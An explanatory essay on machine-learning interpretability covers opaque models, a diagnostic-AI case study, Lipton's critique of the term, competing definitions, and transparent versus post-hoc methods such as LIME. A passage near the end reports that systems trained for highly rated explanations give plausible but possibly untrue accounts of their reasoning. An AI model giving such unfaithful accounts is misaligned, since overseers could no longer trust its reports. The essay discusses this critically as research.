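# Why the interpretability of high-performance models matters, and what the term means

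## Why accurate but opaque models raise a demand for explanation

In machine learning, interpretability is an umbrella term for the ways people can understand a model or its outputs. Researchers use the term in several senses, so anyone who asks for interpretability has to say which one they mean. People ask for it because many of the most accurate models are opaque, or "black boxes". People cannot follow how such a model gets from input to output, either because the calculation is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use these models or would like to, and many people think they should not until somebody can explain the outputs.

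### How a supervised model comes by its answers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, developers set the parameters using examples whose correct answers they already know. For example, a hospital might want to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. Its developers collect the records of past patients. Each record contains features, which are input quantities such as age, blood pressure and number of earlier admissions, and a label, which is whether the patient returned. A simple model has about one parameter per feature, called a weight. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability.

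Training is the search for parameters that bring the outputs close to the labels. Developers choose a loss function L, a formula whose value is large when an output is far from its label. If f(x; θ) is the model's output for features x and parameters θ, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the n examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The usual method starts from random parameters, works out in which direction a small change to each would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats the step a great many times. Nobody writes a rule into the model that patients over eighty with two earlier admissions are at risk. If the finished model behaves as though it contained one, that is because the rule lowered the loss.

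A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly by memorizing their peculiarities, and then do badly on new patients. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training, as a test set, and report the model's accuracy, the share of these examples it gets right. Because of sampling error, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way on 56 test cases, and by four or five on 304.

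### When test accuracy misleads

Test accuracy estimates how well a model will do on cases from the same source as the test set, but the conditions of use often differ, which is a bigger worry than sampling error. For example, hospitals replace their scanners, populations age, and a company trains a model on patients in one country and sells it in another.

Even a change in how common a disease is can matter a good deal. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. On a test set in which half the patients are sick, nine flags in ten are right. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is sick, a thousand patients produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. The model is the same, and its accuracy is still 90%. (A model that never flagged anyone would score 99% there.)

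A shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use, is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital in the example sends its frailest patients to ward 7. These patients come back often, so training gives the ward number a heavy weight. The test set comes from the same hospital and contains the same pattern, so the shortcut raises test accuracy. At a second hospital, where ward 7 is the maternity ward, the model flags healthy new mothers. This ward is invented, but researchers have found real shortcuts in medical models, some just as trivial.

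Developers could catch the fault by testing the model at the second hospital. They could also look at the weights and ask why the ward number has such a large one. That takes a minute when the model has a dozen named features, but it can't be done, at least not this directly, with the models that now lead most fields.

### Why the makers cannot read their own models

Most of those models are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₖ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function g, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

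a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

The result a is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. They are fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. Because the next word in the text serves as the label, developers can train the model on enormous quantities of writing without paying anyone to label it. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models.

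The developers of a network can print out every parameter and activation, but they have no way to interpret them. Reading a billion parameters at one a second would take almost 32 years, and none of the numbers would stand for "age" or "infection". The weight on the ward number belonged to a named feature, whereas a weight in a network's tenth layer multiplies an activation that already mixes the contents of nine earlier layers. Ordinary training adjusts all the parameters for their joint effect on the loss, and nothing in it favours an arrangement a person could follow. Many companies also sell access to a model without letting customers see its parameters.

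### A model that outscores physicians

Opacity does limited harm while a model is worse than the expert using it, because the expert can overrule it. Once the model is better than the expert, the expert's disagreement is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. Models seem to have reached this point in medicine, at least in simulation.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in *Science*, alongside a company announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described the design in an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in stages. The participant, a physician or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for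 example a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever and low blood oxygen. The participant can then ask questions, order tests, or give a single, final diagnosis.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If a participant orders a test that the patient's own doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because the reply "not available" had hinted that the participant was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and found none that gave the answer away. Another language model, the judge, compares the final answer with the published one and scores it from one to five, with four or five counted as correct. Physicians who scored 112 answers disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had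 been too strict.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the top-ranked disease, one objects to needless expense, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system named the expected disease in 83% of the journal's cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

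Most of this accuracy comes from the underlying language model. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated $8,400 cost per case by about $3,000. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised the score on the hard cases from 72% to nearly 87%, but the score on the emergency cases was about 85% with or without it. The panel's discussion is in plain English, but the language model that generates it is as opaque as any other, and the written reasons may not match the model's calculation.

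It is uncertain how far the scores would carry over to a hospital. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version worked without references and averaged 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that such artificial conditions remove the complexity of real practice. Later figures partly support this objection, since references raised the physicians' scores by 14 points, though a gap of 47 points remains. The physicians were also generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team.

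The mix of cases is also a problem. None of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy or have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, and the one-flag-in-twelve arithmetic shows how much those can matter. The emergency cases are closer to daily work. *SDBench*, the benchmark's project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes them as de-identified hospital records. But KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) traces them to a database of emergency room admissions, which probably contains few healthy people.

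The published cases may also have been in a language model's training data. To check for this, the 2025 team held back the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and the system did no worse on them. This check may be less reliable for models released since. A simulation also cannot show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients receive their usual care, those who consent also use MAI-DxO, and researchers compare its assessments with the physicians'.

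Suppose, though, that the scores on the hard cases did hold up. The system is wrong in 17% of them, so a physician with references can be right where the system is wrong in at most 17%. Even if the physician were right in all of those, the system would be right and the physician wrong in 64%. So when only one of them is right, it is the system at least three times out of four. Overruling the system at every disagreement would therefore do harm on balance, but never overruling it would mean accepting all its mistakes. The physician needs a way to tell which cases belong to the 17%, and people hope an explanation will provide one.

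### Three claims about explanation

The word "diagnosis" has both a medical and a technical use here. Clinical diagnosis means identifying a patient's disease, which is what MAI-DxO does. Model diagnosis means finding out why a model is wrong, or why it is right for a bad reason. It comes after fault detection, which means noticing that such a fault exists.

Nori and colleagues read through cases on which MAI-DxO disagreed with the plain language model, which in that version was OpenAI's o3. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model kept attributing the illness to a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ran up $3,431 in costs, including a brain scan, and got the answer wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right answer for $795. The researchers concluded that o3 tended to settle on its first impression.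 They based this on what the two systems had written, without examining any parameters.

People who call for interpretability often conflate claims about acceptance, accreditation and faults, though any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

The claim about acceptance is that experts will not use a model that comes without explanations, which surveys and experiments can test. But acceptance is only worth having if experts also rely on the model appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an explanation persuaded physicians to follow MAI-DxO every time, they would accept the model completely but also follow it in all of its errors.

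Accreditation is formal approval of a model for some use by a regulator, a certifying body or a responsible institution. The claim that accreditation needs explanations can mean that current rules require them, which one can check by reading the rules, or that the rules should require them, which depends on whether good test results can be enough. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of medical AI should cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs. Testers can measure some of this without looking inside the model, as Microsoft's researchers did when they added up the cost of every test a participant ordered.

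The remaining claim, that nobody can find or diagnose a model's faults without explanations, is too strong. A trial at the second hospital would have exposed the ward 7 model's fault without anyone looking at its weights. A more careful version is that some faults will escape every test developers think of running, and only an explanation would reveal them. Diagnosing a fault is harder than detecting it. The trial would show that accuracy had dropped, but not that the ward number was the cause. To establish that, the developers would have to inspect the ward number's weight, or alter the ward number in a few records and see whether the output changed. The second method works even on a completely opaque model, and whether it counts as interpreting the model depends on what "interpreting" means.

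## Lipton's critique of the term interpretability

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers who call a model interpretable seldom explain what they mean. He presented the argument at a machine-learning workshop, and the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version of the paper in 2018. Other researchers have since proposed their own definitions.

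### A word without a definition

Lipton noticed that many papers call a model interpretable as though this were self-evident. He thought either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about which models are interpretable only sound scientific. If researchers shared a definition, they would use the word consistently, and Lipton found that they do not. Some call a model interpretable if a person can grasp the whole model at once. Others require each parameter to have a meaning, or want proof that training will reach a unique solution. Still others apply the word to explanations that a separate method produces after training, even though these may not show how the model works. He concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas.

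The same decision-maker can be interpretable under one of these ideas and not under another. A doctor can usually say why she suspects pneumonia, so people often call human judgement interpretable. But nobody can trace how her brain reached that suspicion, and the process that produces her stated reasons may be different from the one that produced the suspicion.

Many useful words have no exact definition, but it is doubtful that researchers share even a rough idea of what "interpretable" means. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, grants that they have not settled on technical definitions but maintains that a "fuzzy notion" of the terms is not in dispute. Yet it counts a model as interpretable if the model highlights some link between inputs and outputs, or if people can understand its mechanism from its internal structure. A neural network that comes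 with a coloured map of the pixels that most affected its output would meet only the first criterion. A hospital that asked a supplier for "an interpretable model" might receive such a map when it had wanted a model its staff could check by hand.

### What a test score leaves out

Since usage was no guide to the meaning, Lipton asked why people want interpretability. Standard scores such as accuracy use only the model's outputs and the correct labels, so two models that give the same outputs on the test set get the same score, however differently they work. In the readmission example, one model might rely on the ward number and another on signs of frailty, and the two might agree about every test patient at the first hospital. Anyone who still prefers the second model wants something the score does not measure.

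According to Lipton, people want interpretability when a model's training objective differs from what matters in actual use. Some goals are hard to write as a formula. An employer may want an algorithm to pick productive staff while staying ethical and within the law, but it is far from clear how to write a function that measures ethics. The conditions of use can also differ from the training data, as when an online shop adds new products. A model may also learn a shortcut. In an example from the 2018 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, so a model may learn to call everything orange a basketball.

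This argument shows that a demand for interpretability often reflects an unstated goal, but not that interpretation achieves it. Developers can sometimes pursue the goal more directly. If missing a sick patient does far more harm than a false alarm, they can give missed cases a larger weight in the loss function. Lipton himself recommended richer loss functions and performance measures for some problems.

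### The five aims

Lipton found five aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Many papers say that people need interpretability to trust a model. Lipton argues that if trust is only confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should have earned it, and interpretability serves no purpose. If trust is a feeling of ease, understanding the model may well produce that feeling, but the feeling might serve no purpose. Avoiding this dilemma requires saying what the model should be trusted to do. For example, police forces use models that forecast crime to decide where to send officers. One might trust such a model to predict accurately, but not to allow for racial bias in its training data or for the way its forecasts send more officers to neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely.

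Lipton also considered trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a physician is wrong on 20 cases in a hundred and a model on 15. If the model's 15 errors are all among the physician's 20, handing over control adds no new errors. If the physician would have got 10 of those 15 right, then both are wrong on only 5 cases, and a supervisor who always knew which to believe would get 95 right, against 85 for the model alone. Anyone can count this overlap by comparing outputs with the correct answers, without looking inside the model. Interpretability would matter only if it helped the supervisor recognize those 10 cases as they came up.

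The second aim is causality. Supervised models learn associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and researchers hope that interpreting a model will suggest causes. An unobserved factor could always cause both variables, so any cause suggested this way is a hypothesis that scientists have to test by experiment.

By transferability Lipton meant the ability to cope with situations unlike the training data. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. In other cases people change the inputs on purpose. FICO, an American company that produces credit scores, chose a simple type of model partly because it is interpretable. One of the model's features is the borrower's debt ratio. If someone owes $2,000 on a $4,000 limit, the ratio is 50%, and it falls to 25% if the bank raises the limit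 to $8,000. Lipton used the case to show that a model can lose its predictive value once people game it. The case also suggests that the aims can conflict, because borrowers who know what a model rewards can game it more easily.

Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. Lipton compared a model to an academic adviser whose student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Similarly, a diagnostic model could be more helpful if it showed the physician similar past cases, even if they revealed nothing about the model's inner workings.

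The last aim is fair and ethical decisions. Courts use models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, but high accuracy gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. European rules on automated decisions had also raised the prospect of a right to explanation and suggested that people should be able to contest such decisions. In the workshop version, Lipton concluded from this that an explanation must give clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, and that there must be a natural way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they prove false.

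Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "We refused the loan because you missed three payments last year." She can check this against her bank statements, and if she missed none, the bank can correct the record and run the model again. "Your profile resembles those of people who default" gives her nothing to check. But the first explanation contains two claims, that she missed the payments and that the missed payments caused the model to refuse her. She can refute the first from her own records. To test the second, somebody has to run the model on the corrected record and see whether the answer changes. An explanation could be true about her payments but false about the model, and she would then waste her effort on the wrong thing.

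The 2018 version omits the passage on falsifiable explanations and keeps only a remark that an applicant might contest a flawed premise. This is a pity, since the passage sets the most concrete standard in either text. In 2016 Lipton also wrote that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

### What Lipton concluded

Both versions end with the same four conclusions. The first is that linear models, which add up weighted features, are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks. Nobody can work through a linear model with ten thousand features by hand. Developers also often have to replace raw measurements with elaborate combinations of them to bring a linear model's accuracy close to a network's, and then the weights no longer have a plain meaning. One clear advantage of linear models is that mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique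 solution. Lipton denies only that linear models are more interpretable in every sense and at every size. A linear model with a dozen named features is still far more transparent than a language model with billions of parameters.

Lipton also concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable must define the term. Someone who claims that people can understand how a model works can show this directly, but someone who claims that an explanation is useful has to name its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose. A follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), applied the same rule to people who reject interpretability altogether. They argue that society trusts human beings even though they cannot explain their decisions either. Lipton replied that hardly any of the people who say this stop asking others for explanations. A linear model is simple but cannot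 explain what in the world its predictions depend on, which a person often can despite being far more complex. Whether simplicity or this ability to explain matters is partly a question of values, and in his view both camps avoid it by leaving "interpretability" undefined.

Researchers do not seem to have met the demand for evidence. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people took part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with human participants. This figure probably makes the field look worse than it is, because some of the papers must have been theoretical or had aims that need no human test, and a keyword search can miss studies that use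 other words. But even if the true share were ten times as high, more than nine papers in ten would lack such a study.

Lipton's third conclusion is that demanding transparency may reduce performance. Some arguments against opaque models would rule out any model that matches or surpasses people at a complex task. Developers who build transparent models to win doctors' trust may work against the longer-term goal of better health care, and Lipton warned against giving up accuracy merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) disputes that transparency has to reduce accuracy. Even where it does, patients' care depends on the joint decision of physician and model, so a slightly worse model could still lead to better care if physicians used it better, which experiments would need to test.

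Finally, Lipton warned that explanations can mislead, especially when developers train a system to produce ones that people rate highly. The system will learn to give plausible explanations, whether or not they are true. People's explanations can mislead too. Journalists and social scientists have found that admissions and hiring decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often conceal discrimination. In the 2018 text, Lipton complained that research on verbal explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer.

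### Asking what the explanation is for

Some other authors have focused more on why people want interpretability than on what the word means. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, do define interpretability, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This only moves the difficulty to "explain" and "understandable", and they admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their account of when people need explanations is more useful. They argue that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete.

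They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. When part of a problem is missing from its formal statement, nobody can calculate the size of the resulting error. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five such situations:

- A scientist wants knowledge, and cannot state in advance what would count as knowledge.
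- Engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail.
- A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the model may have a bias that nobody thought of.
- The formal objective may be a stand-in for the real one, as when a clinical system optimizes cholesterol levels and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

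This is close to Lipton's mismatch, but it also implies that some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it even though it is imperfect.

They also propose three ways to evaluate an explanation. The most demanding is an experiment in which experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. A less demanding experiment gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation and the input, saying what would have to change to produce a different output, or choosing the better of two explanations. The last of these comes close to asking people what they prefer, as Lipton complained.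 The least demanding evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in, such as the number of features in the model. It is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks what people understand.

These evaluations may disagree, since an explanation might help lay people predict a model's outputs without improving a doctor's accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, then looking for factors that explain the pattern. The table would be one way to test Lipton's claim that interpretability is several things. If it were a single quantity, the methods would rank in the same order on every task, so a changing order would show that one number per method is not enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect several factors to matter, including the user's available time, their expertise,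 and whether they want to understand one decision or the model's general behaviour. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, takes the emphasis on purposes further. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a proposed technical definition captures it. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and there may be other means. Calling the problem a lack of interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of her paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares a causal account of a neural network's output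 to a person who, when asked to justify an answer, describes their neurons firing. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan stops short of a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine, where opacity is a problem only to the extent that it may stop a model from working in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians and models make together.

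Fairness testing lends some support to Krishnan's view. A lender can compare a model's approval and error rates between groups without inspecting its internal workings. Inspecting them may be less conclusive, because harmless-looking features such as a postcode can carry information about race through complicated relationships. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes this point and concludes that interpretability gives "clarity, not a guarantee".

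The weakness of this view is that people can only test for goals they have stated. A lender who compares error rates between men and women will not discover that the model disfavours people who went to rural schools unless someone thinks to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this kind of gap in mind, and looking inside the model might reveal the bias. Krishnan's advice therefore seems right wherever people can state and measure the goal. Elsewhere interpretability may help, though its supporters still have to show that it finds such problems in practice. The new terms are also still somewhat vague, since statisticians measure fairness in several ways and "justification" is imprecise. But it is easier to argue about whether a loan decision was justified than about whether an algorithm is interpretable, because people have long experience of judging such decisions.

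### New definitions

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) try again to define interpretability, distinguishing it from explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether people can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and whether people can connect what they have understood to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, since the form of the equation would stay the same. The formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark matter halos are also interpretable, because it is clear how each parameter shapes the curve. But physicists cannot say why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are not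 fully explainable.

The distinction is useful, and it applies outside physics. If developers find that a readmission model gives ward 7 a large weight, they have interpreted the model in this sense. If they then learn that the hospital sends its frailest patients there, they have explained it. But Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether these are good definitions, and they call interpretability subjective because users decide what they can interpret.

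Gambhir and colleagues also define these terms differently from other researchers. They hold that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable to some degree, because one has to understand something about the model before connecting it to anything. In the XAI survey, a model is explainable if it, or a simpler substitute for it, can be used to describe what informs its decisions. By that definition, an opaque network with a simple substitute is explainable without being interpretable, so a physicist and a software engineer could both use the two words carefully and still contradict each other.

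A different approach is to judge interpretability work by what people can do with it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls such work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability research, such as better performance or safety. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. The paper rates work on two scales. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the work shows that the action helps. In one of the paper's examples of work that rates high on both, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters.

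Orgad and colleagues also object that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with each other. They argue that a method for changing a language model's behaviour should have to outperform ordinary means, such as rewording the instructions or training the model further. On one benchmark they cite, these often did better. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable.

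Actionability largely meets Lipton's demand for a purpose and evidence. It also offers some protection against misleading explanations. An explanation that persuaded physicians to follow a wrong output would change their decisions, but it would fail validation if researchers measured patient outcomes. The main objection is that nobody can predict which findings will be useful, so researchers also need freedom to follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and want to use actionability to evaluate research without requiring it of every paper.

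They do not define interpretability itself. They count any work that "aims to explain or analyze an AI model", without defining either verb. Taken literally, this would include an ordinary accuracy trial at a second hospital, which analyses a model and leads to action, although their examples suggest they mean studies of a model's mechanisms and behaviours. They also have separate criteria for whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether its audience understands it, and whether it improves decisions, and note that the first two are independent. So they have several standards, as Doshi-Velez and Kim did.

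### One experiment under several definitions

Whether the ward number experiment, in which developers alter the number in a few records, counts as interpreting the model depends on the definition. It counts for Gambhir and colleagues because it shows how outputs relate to inputs. It also counts for Orgad and colleagues, and the work would be actionable as well if the developers then removed the ward number and the model did better at the second hospital. For Leblanc, a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its decision process by considering the model alone, so the experiment would more naturally count as explaining it. Many practitioners would probably agree with him. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, found that 10 of 15 interviewees took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner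 workings, regardless of any particular output.

Each of these definitions is clear enough to give an answer here, but the answers differ. The later work has therefore made the term less vague for anyone who adopts a particular definition, but no definition has won general acceptance. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, named the lack of definitions as the field's main open challenge. Its 34 survey responses mentioned six classes of explanation and 40 different methods. In October of that year, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still found the terminology inconsistent.

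Some researchers hope to settle the meaning of interpretability with a mathematical definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a general one, but checking directly whether a model meets it is computationally infeasible, so the paper adds assumptions to make the problem manageable. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) holds that a universal mathematical definition is possible, and argues that its own framework covers the properties researchers have already discussed and can accommodate new ones. A formal definition could make claims about interpretability much more exact, but a hospital would still have to work out which property its doctors need, because that depends on the doctors and their work. Other research has gone ahead without an agreed definition. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), for example, leaves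 definitions largely to Lipton and to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and concentrates on how to do sound experiments.

It may not matter much if "interpretability" keeps several meanings, as long as people who make claims with it say which one they intend. *Position* asks them to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and Lipton would also ask for the purpose and the evidence. "Doctors will not accept a model unless it is interpretable" leaves all of this open, so it cannot be tested. A testable claim would be that doctors follow correct advice more often, and wrong advice less often, when the model lists the findings behind each output. In 2017 Lipton complained that few of the researchers who spoke on doctors' behalf had asked them exactly what they would not accept and what they wanted instead.

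## Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

To make a model understandable, developers can either build one whose workings people can follow or train an opaque one and then extract information about its outputs. Lipton called the first approach transparency and the second post-hoc explanation. Either could produce a list of the findings behind a diagnosis. A transparent model's list would be part of the calculation, while a post-hoc method's list would be a claim about the calculation that somebody would have to check.

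### Three forms of transparency

Transparency can concern the whole model, its parts or its training.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model is automatically simulatable. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A small tree fits on an index card, but one that asks ten questions of each patient can have 1,024 endpoints. Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree. Yet a person could easily follow one patient's ten answers through the large tree, so he suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed to produce a single output.

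A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might check whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model with a simple formula is not decomposable if its features are obscure.

A training procedure is algorithmically transparent when people know how it will behave on new data, for example that it will reach a unique solution. Developers of neural networks have no such guarantee, although their procedures work well in practice. Lipton noted that human beings are not transparent in any of these ways.

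A model can have one form without the others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 methods by the main form each offers. It puts decision trees under simulatability, linear models under decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. K-nearest neighbours finds the past cases most similar to a new one and goes by their labels. The procedure is easy to understand, but a person can't keep thousands of stored cases in mind.

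### When a readable weight misleads

Lipton warned against trusting decomposability blindly, because a feature's weight in a linear model depends on which other features the model includes. His example was flu vaccination, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there are 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people. Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. But 80% of the old are vaccinated, and only 10% of the young.

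| Group | People | Flu cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Young, vaccinated | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 900 | 36 | 4% |

Altogether, 82 of the 900 vaccinated people catch flu, or 9.1%, compared with 76 of the 1,100 unvaccinated, or 6.9%. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination will therefore give that feature a weight of +2.2 percentage points. If the developers add age as a second feature, the weight on vaccination becomes −7.1 points, an average of the effects in the two groups.

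Both models are transparent in all three senses, and neither contains an error. In this population, vaccinated people are more likely to catch flu because they are mostly old. A health official who mistook the first weight for the effect of the vaccine might stop vaccinating the people who benefit most.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton described four common kinds of post-hoc explanation. One is the text explanation, which puts the reasons for an output into words. In one system he discussed, researchers trained one model to choose actions in a game and trained a second on human players' explanations to describe the first model's strategy. The second model learned to write what a player would probably have said, which may have little to do with why the first model acted as it did.

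Visualizations show what a network has learned. For example, researchers can change a picture step by step so that chosen units in an image classifier become more active. One team that tried this saw dog faces appear all over the picture, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.

Local explanations concern one output, or the outputs for very similar inputs. The best known are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output.

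Finally, an explanation by example shows past cases that the model treats as similar to a new one. Developers compare the activations that the new case produces with those of the training cases, and pick the nearest. A physician might learn that the scans nearest to a patient's all showed malignant tumours. Doctors cite case studies in a similar way, but the examples do not reveal which features made the scans similar.

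All four leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy, which Lipton considered an advantage. But he also said the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is "not absolute", because some post-hoc methods are meant to show what a model's parameters mean, which is one of the aims of transparency.

A large decision tree also fits neither category neatly. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a separate program can extract the short rule that applies to one patient. The program runs after training, but the rule is exactly what the tree computes. They suggest asking whether the information in an explanation comes directly from the model's own structure, or from a second model or a different representation of the data. For judging whether an explanation is true, this matters more than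 whether it was produced before or after training.

### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its part in one output. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of the model's partial derivatives at the input x:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₚ)

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. These rates are the constant weights in a linear model, but they vary with the input in a neural network. If the features are pixels, colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative produces a saliency map. Lipton cautioned that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

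Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that makes larger changes to the input. It is called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME first breaks the input into parts that people recognize, such as the words in a message or patches of a photograph. It removes some parts at random, runs the opaque model on what remains, and repeats this perhaps 5,000 times. It then fits a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the results, and the surrogate's weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

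Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered input, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original input x remain, and f(z) is the opaque model's output. The factor π(z) gives less weight to altered inputs at a greater distance D from x, and σ controls how fast the weight falls. The term Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates, in practice by limiting the number of parts they can use.

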